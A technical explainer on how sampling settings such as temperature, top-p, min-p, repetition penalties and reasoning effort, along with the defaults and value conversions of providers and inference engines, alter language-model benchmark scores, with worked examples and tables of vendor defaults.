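# How Sampling Settings and Provider Defaults Change Language Model Test Scores

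## The settings that shape a model's reply

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how probable each possible continuation is. The reply also depends on settings outside the weights. These control how much chance enters the choice of each word, which unlikely words the software discards, how strongly it discourages repetition, how long the reply may run and how much the model reasons first. Whoever sends a request can usually choose these values, and the company or program running the model fills in any that the request omits. Two tests of the same model can therefore use different values to generate the replies from which benchmark scores and refusal counts are calculated.

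### From scores to text

Models read and write text in tokens, which in English range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* gives an average of about four characters per token and shows "ChatGPT is great!" split into six tokens.

To produce a reply, the model takes the text so far and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. An inference engine, the software that runs the model, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This process repeats until the engine draws a token that marks the end of the reply or the reply reaches its length limit.

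Because every token becomes part of the input for the next, one different draw early in a reply can lead to a completely different reply. The chance of an unsuitable token appearing also grows with the length of the reply. If such a token has a one in a thousand chance of appearing at each step, a 2,000-token reply has about an 86 percent chance of containing it at least once.

### Temperature

Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before softmax. For token i with logit z_i, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the resulting probability as:

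p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 the model's own probabilities stand. A lower value stretches the gaps between logits and favours the likeliest token; a higher value shrinks them. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0:

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
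| B | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

(Rounding makes some columns add up to slightly more than one.)

As T approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so engines treat that value as a special case. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to switch to greedy or near-greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token instead of sampling.

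Whether a lower temperature raises a test score depends on whether the most likely token is correct. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of asking for Australia's capital. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne, Sydney and other cities, so random sampling will sometimes pick a wrong city. In the table, moving from T = 1 to T = 0.5 raises the chance of a correct reply from 0.67 to 0.87 if A is the correct answer, but halves it if B is correct.

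### Rules that discard unlikely tokens

A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given step. Each wrong token has a tiny probability, but Holtzman and colleagues found that together they are sampled often enough to make text drawn from the full distribution incoherent. Three common rules exclude unlikely tokens by keeping a set of candidates, setting every other probability to zero and rescaling the candidates' probabilities to sum to one.

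Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it to write stories, drawing each word from the 10 most likely candidates. The weakness of top-k is that k is fixed. A small k discards good tokens when dozens of continuations would be reasonable, and a large k keeps poor tokens when one token dominates. Rescaling the remaining probabilities then makes those poor tokens more likely than before.

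Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p, or nucleus sampling, as the remedy. It ranks the tokens from most to least likely and keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1 in the example, A alone reaches only 0.67, but A and B together reach 0.91, so the rule removes C. After rescaling, A has a probability of 0.73 and B has 0.27.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which drops any token whose probability is below a base value times the probability of the most likely token. The user picks the base value, usually between 0.05 and 0.1. With a base value of 0.1 at T = 1, the threshold is 0.067, and C stays with a probability of 0.09. At T = 0.5 the threshold rises to 0.087 and C falls to 0.02, so min-p drops it. One of the paper's examples is a sentence that calls a rainbow the result of the refraction, reflection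 and dispersion of something. The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3 percent at T = 1 but only 34.4 percent at T = 3. Top-p raised the latter to only 38.2 percent because it kept many unlikely tokens. Min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight" and gave "light" 80.9 percent.

### Penalties for repetition

Keskar and colleagues introduced the repetition penalty because greedy decoding tends to repeat phrases, even in large models. They divided the logit of every token that had already appeared by a factor θ and recommended a value of about 1.2. At θ = 1.0 the penalty is off. The original formula had a flaw: dividing a negative logit by a number above one moves it towards zero, which makes the token more likely. Current engines therefore treat the two signs differently, as Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, documents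 for the Hugging Face Transformers library and for the engines vLLM and llama.cpp:

z' = z / θ if z is zero or more; z' = z × θ if z is negative

Suppose an engine decodes greedily, the two leading tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.9, and only the first has already appeared in the text. Without a repetition penalty, the engine picks the first token. With a penalty of θ = 1.1, that token's logit falls to 2.0 / 1.1 = 1.82, so the engine picks the second. In general, a positive leading logit z falls below an unpenalized runner-up when the original gap between them is smaller than z × (1 − 1/θ), which is 0.18 here. Hollows checked this condition on 48,919 positions in code generated by StarCoder2-7B, and it predicted the changed tokens almost perfectly.

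The condition depends on the size of the logit as well as on the gap. Softmax responds only to differences between logits, so subtracting 1 from every logit leaves every probability unchanged. The two tokens then have logits of 1.0 and 0.9. The penalty lowers the first to 0.91, which is still higher, so the engine now writes the first token. The output changed even though the starting probabilities and the penalty were the same.

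Real models differ in this way. Hollows found that 17 percent of the already-used tokens had positive logits in GPT-2, compared with 95 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. He then ran each of five models twice with θ = 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted, and between 58 and 96 percent of the greedy tokens differed between the two runs. With θ = 1.0, none did. The percentages are high partly because two replies rarely line up again after they diverge, but on four of the five models they typically diverged early, between the fourth and tenth token. A penalty of 1.1 therefore does not have the same strength on every model.

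Presence and frequency penalties subtract instead of dividing, which makes them immune to such shifts. If a token has already appeared c times in the reply, OpenAI gives the adjusted logit as:

z' = z − c × (frequency penalty) − (presence penalty, if c is at least 1)

The presence penalty subtracts the same amount from a token's score however often the token has appeared, while the frequency penalty subtracts more with each use. In the example, a presence penalty of 0.2 lowers the first token's score from 2.0 to 1.8 after its first use, which puts the second token ahead. A frequency penalty of 0.05 puts the second token ahead only after the third use.

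Engines also differ in the text they search for repeats. vLLM applies the repetition penalty to tokens from both the prompt and the reply, but the other two penalties only to the reply, according to *sampling_params*, the source file that defines its settings. In vLLM, a repetition penalty therefore makes words from an exam question less likely to appear in the answer. By default, llama.cpp searches only a limited window of recent tokens.

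### Length and reasoning effort

The output-token limit, often called max_tokens, sets the maximum number of tokens in a reply. It does not affect the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. When a reply reaches the limit, the engine stops, even in mid-sentence, and a scoring program that looks for a final answer may find none. The limit matters most for reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before the answer. That hidden reasoning usually counts towards the limit, so a model can reach the limit before it writes any of the answer.

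Reasoning effort controls how much a reasoning model reasons before it answers, commonly on a scale such as low, medium and high. No formula defines the levels, and "high" may mean different amounts of reasoning on different models. Higher effort uses more tokens, so a limit that is ample at low effort may cut replies short at high effort. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level reasoning, allows for this by giving models 2,048 output tokens when they answer directly and 8,192 when they think first.

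### Why the order matters

When a request combines several of these settings, the order in which they are applied depends on the engine. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) traced the order in the code of vLLM 0.11.0, which applies temperature, then top-k, then top-p, and then draws the token. Hugging Face's library and the engine SGLang also filter after temperature, according to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026). By default, llama.cpp starts with the penalties, continues through top-k, top-p and min-p, and applies temperature last, according to the blog post *Sampling args in llama-server*.

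With T = 2 and top-p = 0.9, the three-token example gives different results under the two orders. If temperature comes first, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A and B together reach only 0.81, so top-p keeps all three tokens, and C appears in almost one reply in five. If top-p comes first, it works on the probabilities at T = 1 and removes C. Temperature then flattens the remaining probabilities to 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B, and C never appears.

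At low temperatures, the order has the opposite effect. If the engine applies T = 0.4 first, A alone has a probability of 0.92, so top-p removes every other token and the engine always picks A. If it applies temperature last, B remains and appears about 8% of the time. Two engines can therefore receive identical requests and sample from different sets of tokens.

Top-k avoids this problem because dividing all logits by the same number never changes their ranking, but top-p and min-p are affected because they use probabilities, which flatten as T rises. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Min-k Sampling* that temperature should control variety among plausible tokens but not determine which tokens are plausible. Their method filters on raw logits and applies temperature afterwards. They report that with the usual filters, more than 90 percent of the candidates are noise once the temperature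 exceeds 2.0. Most tests use much lower temperatures, so the effect is usually smaller.

Filters also interact. vLLM applies top-p to the rescaled probabilities of the tokens that top-k keeps. In the example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.7 on its own keeps A and B, because A has a probability of only 0.67. If a top-k of 2 comes first, rescaling raises A to 0.73 and top-p keeps only A, so the two mild filters together have the same effect as greedy decoding.

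The order in which penalties are applied can also change which token ranks first. *Sampling parameters*, from the manual of the engine mistral.rs, puts them after temperature and the filters. Suppose the logits are again 2.0 and 1.9, the first token has already been used, the presence penalty is 0.15, and T = 0.5. If the penalty comes first, the used token drops to 1.85 and falls behind. If temperature comes first, the logits become 4.0 and 3.8, and the penalty lowers the used token to 3.85, so it stays ahead.

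At temperature 0, the top-k, top-p and min-p filters have no effect because none of them can remove the most likely token. Top-k keeps it for any k of at least 1, top-p always admits it first, and min-p sets its threshold from that token's probability. When a request sets temperature to 0, vLLM turns the filters off by resetting top-p to 1, top-k to 0 and min-p to 0. It does not reset the penalties, which can still change which token is chosen, as in the greedy choice between 2.0 and 1.9. A paper that reports only "temperature 0" rules out top-p and top-k as sources of difference, but not the repetition penalty, the output limit or the reasoning effort.

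### Hidden variables and random variation

A hidden variable is a setting that affects the score, differs between two tests and goes unreported. All three conditions must hold. Top-p can differ between two greedy tests without affecting the scores. An unreported repetition penalty doesn't distort a comparison if both tests left it at 1.0. If both papers report their output limits, a reader can at least see that one model's limit was four times the other's. But if one team runs a model with a repetition penalty of 1.1, another runs it with the penalty off, and both report only that they used temperature 0, their scores differ for a reason that neither paper reports.

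*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) gives a similar name to the inference engine itself. The name can fit because engines apply settings in different orders, so the same values can have different effects. A published value may also not be the one that took effect. Modular, which makes software for running models, warns in its handbook *LLM inference parameters* that some providers ignore a setting, reject it or implement it differently under the same name. *SyntaxBench* comes close to full disclosure by publishing its temperature, top-p, repetition penalty, output limits and stop sequences, but it promises identical outputs only for a given version of the engine.

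At any temperature above 0, the same request can produce different replies because the engine makes a new random draw each time. If a model answers each of 100 test questions with one token from the example, and A is always correct, its average score at T = 1 is 67, and single runs typically land within about 5 points of that. Averaging ten runs narrows the spread to about 1.5 points. At T = 0.5 the average score is 87. Repeating the test at T = 1 would not close this 20-point gap, because repetition only makes the estimate of the score at T = 1 more precise.

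A seed, a number that starts the random generator, can make a run repeatable by fixing one random draw out of many, although OpenAI promises only mostly identical outputs with a seed. Greedy decoding removes the draw, but *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) cites earlier findings that replies at temperature 0 can still change from run to run. These changes come from rounding errors that vary with the hardware and with the number of requests the engine handles at once. The paper's own experiment ranked eight model variants by how consistently they answered, and the full ranking did not hold up on re-examination. A difference between two published scores may therefore reflect both different settings and random variation. Repeating each test at its own setting measures the random variation, but only running both models at the same setting removes the effect of different settings.

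## Where defaults come from and how recommended settings get lost

The temperature a tester sets in a script can differ from the one the engine uses. A request passes through several layers of software before it reaches the model, and each layer can add, change or drop a setting. The model's developer may also supply values in a file that the tester never opens. A paper can therefore describe its script accurately and still report settings that the engine did not use.

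### The path of a request

Suppose a researcher's script sends a benchmark question to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The script sets the temperature to 0.6 and leaves every other sampling setting unspecified.

The script first calls a client library, a package that puts the question and the settings into the format the API expects. The library can lose a setting. TanStack, whose library connects applications to several model providers, moved temperature, top-p and the output limit into a group of options specific to each provider. According to TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a temperature left in its old position has no effect. A library can also add settings. In early 2025, OpenAI's command-line tool sent a temperature and a top-p value to the reasoning model o3-mini even when the user had specified neither, and the API rejected the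 request.

The request may then go to a router, which picks a provider. The software kit for OpenRouter, one such router, has a data type for default parameters, with optional fields for temperature, top-p, top-k and three penalties, so a router can hold defaults separate from the provider's. Reasoning defaults can differ too. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's own API defaults to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason, at high effort. OpenRouter leaves reasoning off for Anthropic's models unless the request turns it on. A request that doesn't mention reasoning can therefore get a reply produced with reasoning from Anthropic directly and one produced without it through OpenRouter.

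The provider receives the request next and may fill in missing settings. Atlas Cloud's *DeepSeek V3 0324* lists a default temperature of 0.7 for that model. According to Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025), Together AI instead takes its defaults from generation_config.json, the file of recommended settings that developers publish with a model's weights. If the file has no value for a setting, Together AI passes none.

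Last comes the inference engine, which needs a value for every setting before it can draw a token. Modular documents the order for its own engine: the user's value comes first, then the value in the developer's file, then the engine's built-in default. Adding the layers above the engine gives this order for each setting, from the value that prevails over all others to the one of last resort:

1. a value that the provider imposes, whatever the request contains
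2. the value in the request, as the client library and router pass it on
3. a default that the router or provider fills in
4. the value in generation_config.json, if the engine reads the file
5. the engine's built-in default

A provider's default overrides the value in the developer's file because the engine receives the default as part of the request and can't distinguish it from a value the researcher chose.

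The order applies to each setting separately, so one reply can depend on values from several layers. Together AI's example is Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, whose file sets the temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.9. If a researcher's request sets only the temperature, to 1.0, top-p still comes from the file and top-k from the engine. Top-p then cuts off the least likely tokens, which together hold up to a tenth of the probability, though the researcher may believe the model is sampling from its full distribution.

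If a request leaves out a setting, a default applies. If the request includes the setting, the service may use the value as sent, ignore it, convert it to another value, or reject the request with an error. Unless there is an error, the reply looks normal, and the tester can't tell from it whether the engine used the value in the script.

### When a request leaves a setting out

vLLM changed its own order of precedence in 2025. Before that, it read the developer's file only if the user asked for it. vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, an example script from that period, loads the file by setting an option to "auto". A comment in the script explains that the option was off by default to match earlier versions. Without it, the engine used its built-in defaults, including vLLM's standard temperature of 1.0. The release notes for version 0.8.0 list the reversal among the breaking changes: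 vLLM now takes temperature and other sampling settings from the model's file by default. The same release stopped supplying a default seed, so users who want repeatable runs must set one.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the change lowered the default temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 and the default top-p from 1.0 to 0.9. In the three-token example from the previous section, the new defaults raise the chance of picking token A from 0.67 to 0.84. Two teams could send identical requests that omit both settings to the same weights and get different scores because only one team had upgraded vLLM.

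The switch also affected Qwen2.5-VL, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that reads images as well as text. Its file sets top-p to 0.001 and top-k to 1, which leaves only one candidate token at each step, whatever the temperature. In March 2025, after a user reported a problem with sampling, a member of the vLLM project traced it to those two values. A researcher who tested the model at five temperatures on such a server would get nearly identical scores and might wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't matter for this model.

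There are two ways around this. vLLM's *OpenAI Compatible Server* describes an option, `--generation-config vllm`, that makes the server ignore the developer's file. A user who doesn't control the server can set top-k in the request. OpenAI's client library has no top-k field, so the user has to pass it through the general-purpose field `extra_body`.

The result also depends on how a researcher runs vLLM. A server uses the file to fill in any setting that a request omits. When a script loads the engine directly, vLLM uses the file only if the script passes no sampling settings at all. If the script sets a temperature of 0.6, the other settings come from the engine's built-in defaults. With Qwen2.5-VL, the script samples from the whole vocabulary, while a server given the same temperature always picks the top token.

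Other software has its own defaults. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for hosting models, defaults to a temperature of 1.0 with top-p, top-k and min-p turned off, according to NVIDIA's *Sampling Control*. The *Modelfile Reference* for Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, lists mildly restrictive defaults: a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.9.

Ollama's defaults have also changed. In April 2025, *LLM Sampling Parameters Guide* (2025) listed a repetition penalty of 1.1 and a min-p of 0.0 for Ollama, compared with 1.0 (off) and 0.1 for llama.cpp. Ollama's current documentation gives a penalty of 1.0. A paper that used Ollama in early 2025 and reported only "temperature 0" probably applied a penalty of 1.1, unless the settings packaged with the model turned it off.

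Ollama doesn't limit the length of a reply by default, but its documented default context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, is only 2,048 tokens. A reasoning model can fill that window before it finishes thinking.

Default reasoning effort also varies. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, offers low, high and max effort. The default is max, according to Kimi's *模型参数参考* ("Model Parameter Reference"). DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, turns reasoning on by default and sets the effort to high, according to its *思考模式* ("Thinking Mode"). A benchmark that runs Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model at default effort therefore tests only Kimi K3 at its highest level.

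The table shows what applies when a request omits a setting. Entries describe documentation current in October 2026 unless dated earlier.

| Software or service | Default |
|---|---|
| vLLM server | The developer's file; otherwise temperature 1.0 with the filters off |
| NVIDIA NIM | Temperature 1.0; top-p, top-k and min-p off |
| Ollama | Temperature 0.8, top-k 40, top-p 0.9, min-p off, repetition penalty off |
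| Ollama, April 2025 (*LLM Sampling Parameters Guide*) | Repetition penalty 1.1, min-p off |
| llama.cpp, April 2025 (*LLM Sampling Parameters Guide*) | Repetition penalty off, min-p 0.1 |
| Together AI, July 2025 | The developer's file; otherwise no value passed |
| Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Temperature 0.7, top-p 1.0, presence and frequency penalties 0 |
| DeepSeek API, thinking mode | Reasoning effort high |
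| Kimi API, K3 | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, presence and frequency penalties 0, reasoning effort max |

### How developers' recommendations get lost

Developers publish recommended settings in generation_config.json, the model card (the page that describes the model) or their API documentation. Anyone who runs the model elsewhere has to find and copy all of these values, because the settings interact.

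The file on Hugging Face's *generation config* page sets the temperature to 0.8, top-p to 0.6 and top-k to 2. In vLLM, top-k first leaves two tokens, and top-p then drops the second whenever the first has at least 60 percent of their combined probability, so the result is close to greedy decoding. In the three-token example, vLLM always picks A with these settings, but only 73 percent of the time with the temperature of 0.8 alone. If a paper reports only "the developer's recommended temperature of 0.8", readers can't tell whether it also used the recommended top-p and top-k.

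Ollama distributes models in packages that can include their own settings, so whether users get the recommended settings can depend on whoever builds the package. According to the Ollama 0.17.5 changelog, which the account Package Updates copied to the Cloudron forum, Qwen3.5 models were repeating themselves because their packages had no presence penalty. The fix came with a warning that users might have to download the models again. Someone who updated Ollama but kept the old download could still be running Qwen3.5 without the penalty.

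Sometimes the recommendation itself is unclear. A user of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reported on the Qwen team's Hugging Face page that the model card gave two sets of values for the same use, reasoning tasks with thinking turned off. Both had a temperature of 1.0, no min-p and no repetition penalty. One set had a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 20 and a presence penalty of 1.5. The other had a top-p of 1.0, a top-k of 40 and a presence penalty of 2.0.

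At T = 1, a presence penalty of 1.5 divides the odds of an already used token against an unused one by about 4.5, and a penalty of 2.0 divides them by about 7.4. A later comment in the same discussion reports that the two sections of the card now agree. Before the correction, a researcher could have used either set of values and truthfully written that the settings came from the developer.

Sample code is another source of accidental settings. SiliconFlow's provider page *DeepSeek-V3 API, Fine-Tuning, Deployment* shows a request with a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.7, a top-k of 50, a frequency penalty of 0.5 and an output limit of 512 tokens. These are example values, not SiliconFlow's defaults, but a programmer who copies the request copies them too. The frequency penalty subtracts 5 from the logit of a token that has already appeared ten times, which divides its odds against an unused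 token by about 148 at T = 1. This can lower scores on mathematics and coding tests, where answers constantly reuse the same symbols, and the output limit cuts off the many solutions that run past 512 tokens.

These are the values that developers have given for several models, with the place where each appears:

| Model | Developer's values | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | generation_config.json |
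| Qwen2.5-VL | Top-p 0.001, top-k 1 | generation_config.json |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reasoning tasks with thinking off | Temperature 1.0, min-p and repetition penalty off; top-p, top-k and presence penalty differed within the card until a correction | Model card |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Temperature 0.3 | Model card |
| Kimi K2.6 | Temperature 1.0 with thinking, 0.6 without; top-p 0.95 | API documentation, as fixed values |

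### When the service converts a value

DeepSeek-V3-0324, an update that DeepSeek released in March 2025, has a recommended temperature of 0.3. Many programs send 1.0 because it is the usual default, so DeepSeek built a conversion into its API. DeepSeek gives the formula in the model card:

T_model = 0.3 × T_api, if T_api is between 0 and 1

T_model = T_api − 0.7, if T_api is above 1 and at most 2

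A requested temperature of 1.0 becomes 0.3, and a requested 0.6 becomes 0.18. To run the model at 0.6, a user has to request 1.3. The table applies the formula to the three-token example and compares the results with those from a provider that uses the requested temperature unchanged.

| Requested temperature | Temperature in DeepSeek's API | Chance of token A in DeepSeek's API | Chance of token A without conversion |
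|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The conversion protects users of DeepSeek's own API who never set the temperature, but it causes trouble for anyone who sets it on purpose or switches providers. A user who reads that 0.3 is the best setting and sends 0.3 to DeepSeek gets 0.09. A user who sends 1.0 to DeepSeek, likes the results and moves the same code to a provider without the conversion gets an actual temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.3. Leaving the temperature out doesn't solve the problem, because providers have different defaults. DeepSeek's default of 1.0 becomes 0.3, while Atlas Cloud's documented default for the same model is 0.7. If Atlas Cloud passes that value to the engine unchanged, the chance of picking A is 0.77 there and 0.96 at DeepSeek.

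The provider Inference.net copies the formula from the model card onto its page *DeepSeek V3 0324*, including the remark that a temperature of 1.0 sent "via API" equals a model temperature of 0.3. DeepSeek wrote that remark about its own API, but a reader could easily take it to describe Inference.net's.

DeepSeek also converts top-p on its newer model deepseek-flash. There, top-p takes effect only in thinking mode, and DeepSeek raises any value below 0.95 to 0.95. A researcher who compares top-p at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in that mode is therefore testing the same setting three times.

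DeepSeek uses a table to convert the reasoning effort a user requests into the effort the model runs at, and that table has changed. Under an earlier version in DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, requesting low effort from V4 Pro produced high effort, and requesting "xhigh" produced max. DeepSeek announced that it would revise the V4 Pro entries in early August 2026. The current table maps low to low and xhigh to high. It also accepts other companies' names, converting "minimal" to low, "medium" to high and "ultra" to max. A test that requested low effort from V4 Pro under the earlier table therefore measured high effort, while the same test under the current table would measure low effort. A plot of score against requested effort could also show medium, high and xhigh as three separate points even though DeepSeek runs all three at high.

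### When the service ignores a value

In thinking mode, DeepSeek ignores temperature, presence penalty and frequency penalty. The API accepts all three without an error so that existing software keeps working. Because thinking mode is on by default, setting the temperature to 0 has no effect unless the request also turns thinking off.

DeepSeek's API used to return an error when a request set a temperature for its reasoning model. In *deepseek-reasoner fails in Cursor because of a temperature issue*, a user of the code editor Cursor posted this error, which appeared because the editor sent a temperature. The error stopped the user from working but made the problem obvious. The API now silently ignores the value, which fixed the compatibility problem but removed the warning.

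Whether DeepSeek uses a requested value can depend on other parts of the request. For V4 Pro, it uses the requested top-p when thinking is off and ignores it when thinking is on. In thinking mode, it sets top-p to 0.95 if the request lets the model call tools, such as a search function, and to 1.0 otherwise. A researcher who runs V4 Pro in thinking mode on a mathematics test without tools and then on a tool-use test gets two different top-p values without changing any sampling setting.

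Routers ignore values too. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts temperature, top-p or top-k. When a request includes them, OpenRouter drops them and the request succeeds, with no warning in the reply. If a paper tested Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter and reports a temperature of 0, that setting had no effect.

A setting can also go unused because its name differs from one provider to the next. DeepSeek switches thinking on or off through a `thinking` field with the type "enabled" or "disabled". Alibaba Cloud uses `enable_thinking` for DeepSeek-V3.2. According to Parasail's *Model-Specific Parameters*, Parasail uses a true or false value inside `chat_template_kwargs` for DeepSeek V3.1. A researcher who moves a script between these services has to rewrite this field and then check whether the replies contain reasoning as intended. If the field has no effect, the test may compare a run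 with reasoning to one without it.

### When the service rejects a value

Kimi fixes the sampling settings of its recent models. K2.6 runs at a temperature of 1.0 with thinking and 0.6 without. Its top-p is 0.95 and both subtractive penalties are 0. K2.7 Code and K3 always run at 1.0, with the same top-p and penalties. Sending any other value returns an error, and Kimi advises users to leave the temperature out of their requests. These models also return only one reply per request, so a tester who wants ten replies to measure random variation has to send ten requests.

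The restriction dates back at least to K2.5, whose settings Kimi's *Models Overview* lists as unmodifiable. Older Kimi models had adjustable defaults. According to Kimi's *Model Parameter Reference*, a request that didn't set a temperature ran at 0.0 on the moonshot-v1 series, 0.6 on K2 and 1.0 on K2 Thinking. A script that left temperature out would therefore go from greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 1.0 when it switched from moonshot-v1 to K2 Thinking.

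Fixed settings make tests on the developer's own API easier to compare, because everyone who uses the same model and thinking mode gets the same values. They also rule out some experiments, such as measuring how K2.6 behaves at temperature 0 through Kimi's API. Other companies host Kimi's open-weight models and can choose different settings, which is one reason Kimi runs its own checks on their services.

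Anthropic has tightened its rules on sampling settings with successive models. Its *Release Notes* for August 2025 state that Claude Opus 4.1 does not allow a request to set both temperature and top-p. The same rule applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so code that set both for Sonnet 3.7 fails with the newer model. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer who had worked through Anthropic's migration guide reported that Opus 4.7 returns a 400 error (invalid request) for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k.

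Claude Opus 5 also restricts reasoning settings. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request can turn thinking off only at an effort level of high or below, and the API returns an error at xhigh or max. A test therefore can't cover every combination of thinking and effort on this model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept temperature and top-p only when the reasoning effort is "none", according to *feat(openai/azure): enable temperature when reasoning_effort=none*, henry-fung's proposed change to Dify, a platform for building AI applications. At any other effort, the API returns an error. A tester who wants temperature 0 for these models has to turn reasoning off, so a test at temperature 0 can compare a model that isn't reasoning with one that is. With the proposed change, Dify would also remove temperature from any request with a higher effort. That would prevent the error, but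 a user who set a temperature would no longer learn that it had no effect.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, doesn't offer that choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort levels from low to max, but not "none". CometAPI's *GPT-6 Astra at a Glance*, a reseller's summary of OpenAI's advice, tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests. That is secondhand, but LiteLLM's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the same restriction for its client library. LiteLLM had special handling for models whose names began with "gpt-5", so older versions sent Astra's temperature and max_tokens unchanged, and OpenAI rejected them. LiteLLM advised users who hadn't yet upgraded to leave the temperature unset and send the output limit under its newer name, max_completion_tokens. Evaluators who require temperature 0 for every model must therefore either exempt Astra from the rule or leave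 it out.

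## Why greedy decoding makes reasoning models repeat themselves

Evaluators often choose temperature 0, or greedy decoding, because it removes the random draw and makes a test easier to repeat. For Qwen3 models in thinking mode, Qwen's *Quickstart* warns against greedy decoding because of "performance degradation and endless repetitions". It recommends a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 20 and no min-p. A request for temperature 0 overrides the 0.6 in the model's generation_config.json.

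Other developers give similar advice. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), they usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops. In a loop, the model repeats the same text until it reaches the output-token limit, so the reply usually contains no final answer.

Repetition was a problem before reasoning models. Holtzman and colleagues, whose paper introduced top-p, drew wide attention to it in 2019 and 2020 by showing that low temperatures make models such as GPT-2 write generic, repetitive text. The problem became milder as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models. These models are trained on chains of thought, which contain many restatements, second attempts and returns to earlier points.

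### How often models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured looping in nine open reasoning models. They collected 20 replies to each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest, at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per reply. They kept each developer's top-k and top-p settings and left the repetition penalty off, so only the temperature changed between runs.

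A reply counted as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The table gives the share of replies that looped under greedy decoding, at this threshold and at a stricter one of 60 appearances. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | At least 20 appearances | At least 60 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% |
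| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

All nine models looped at low temperatures, and they looped less as the temperature rose. Within a family, smaller models looped more. The OpenThinker3 models were trained on QwQ-32B's replies, a method called distillation. The 1.5B model looped in 30 percent of its replies, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B. A model that had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than QwQ-32B does, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause of looping.

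At temperature 0, most of the 20 replies per problem are near copies of one another, so they add little evidence. The percentages are therefore based on about 60 separate cases per model. The gap between student and teacher is roughly 18 problems against 2, which is too large to be chance, but a two-point difference between the Phi-4 models is not meaningful.

Harder problems produced more loops, except in the Phi-4 models. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by accuracy at T = 0.8 and compared the hardest 20 with the easiest 20. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of the hard problems and 13 percent of the easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on problems they could solve, because they often gave the right answer and then repeated a sentence about producing the answer in plain text.

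The measured loop rate also depends on the definition of a loop. When Pipis and colleagues loosened their definition to 10 tokens appearing 10 times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4 to 49 percent. They read the newly flagged replies and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that reused one mathematical expression. Loop rates from papers with different detectors are therefore not comparable.

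### How training can favour a step that leads nowhere

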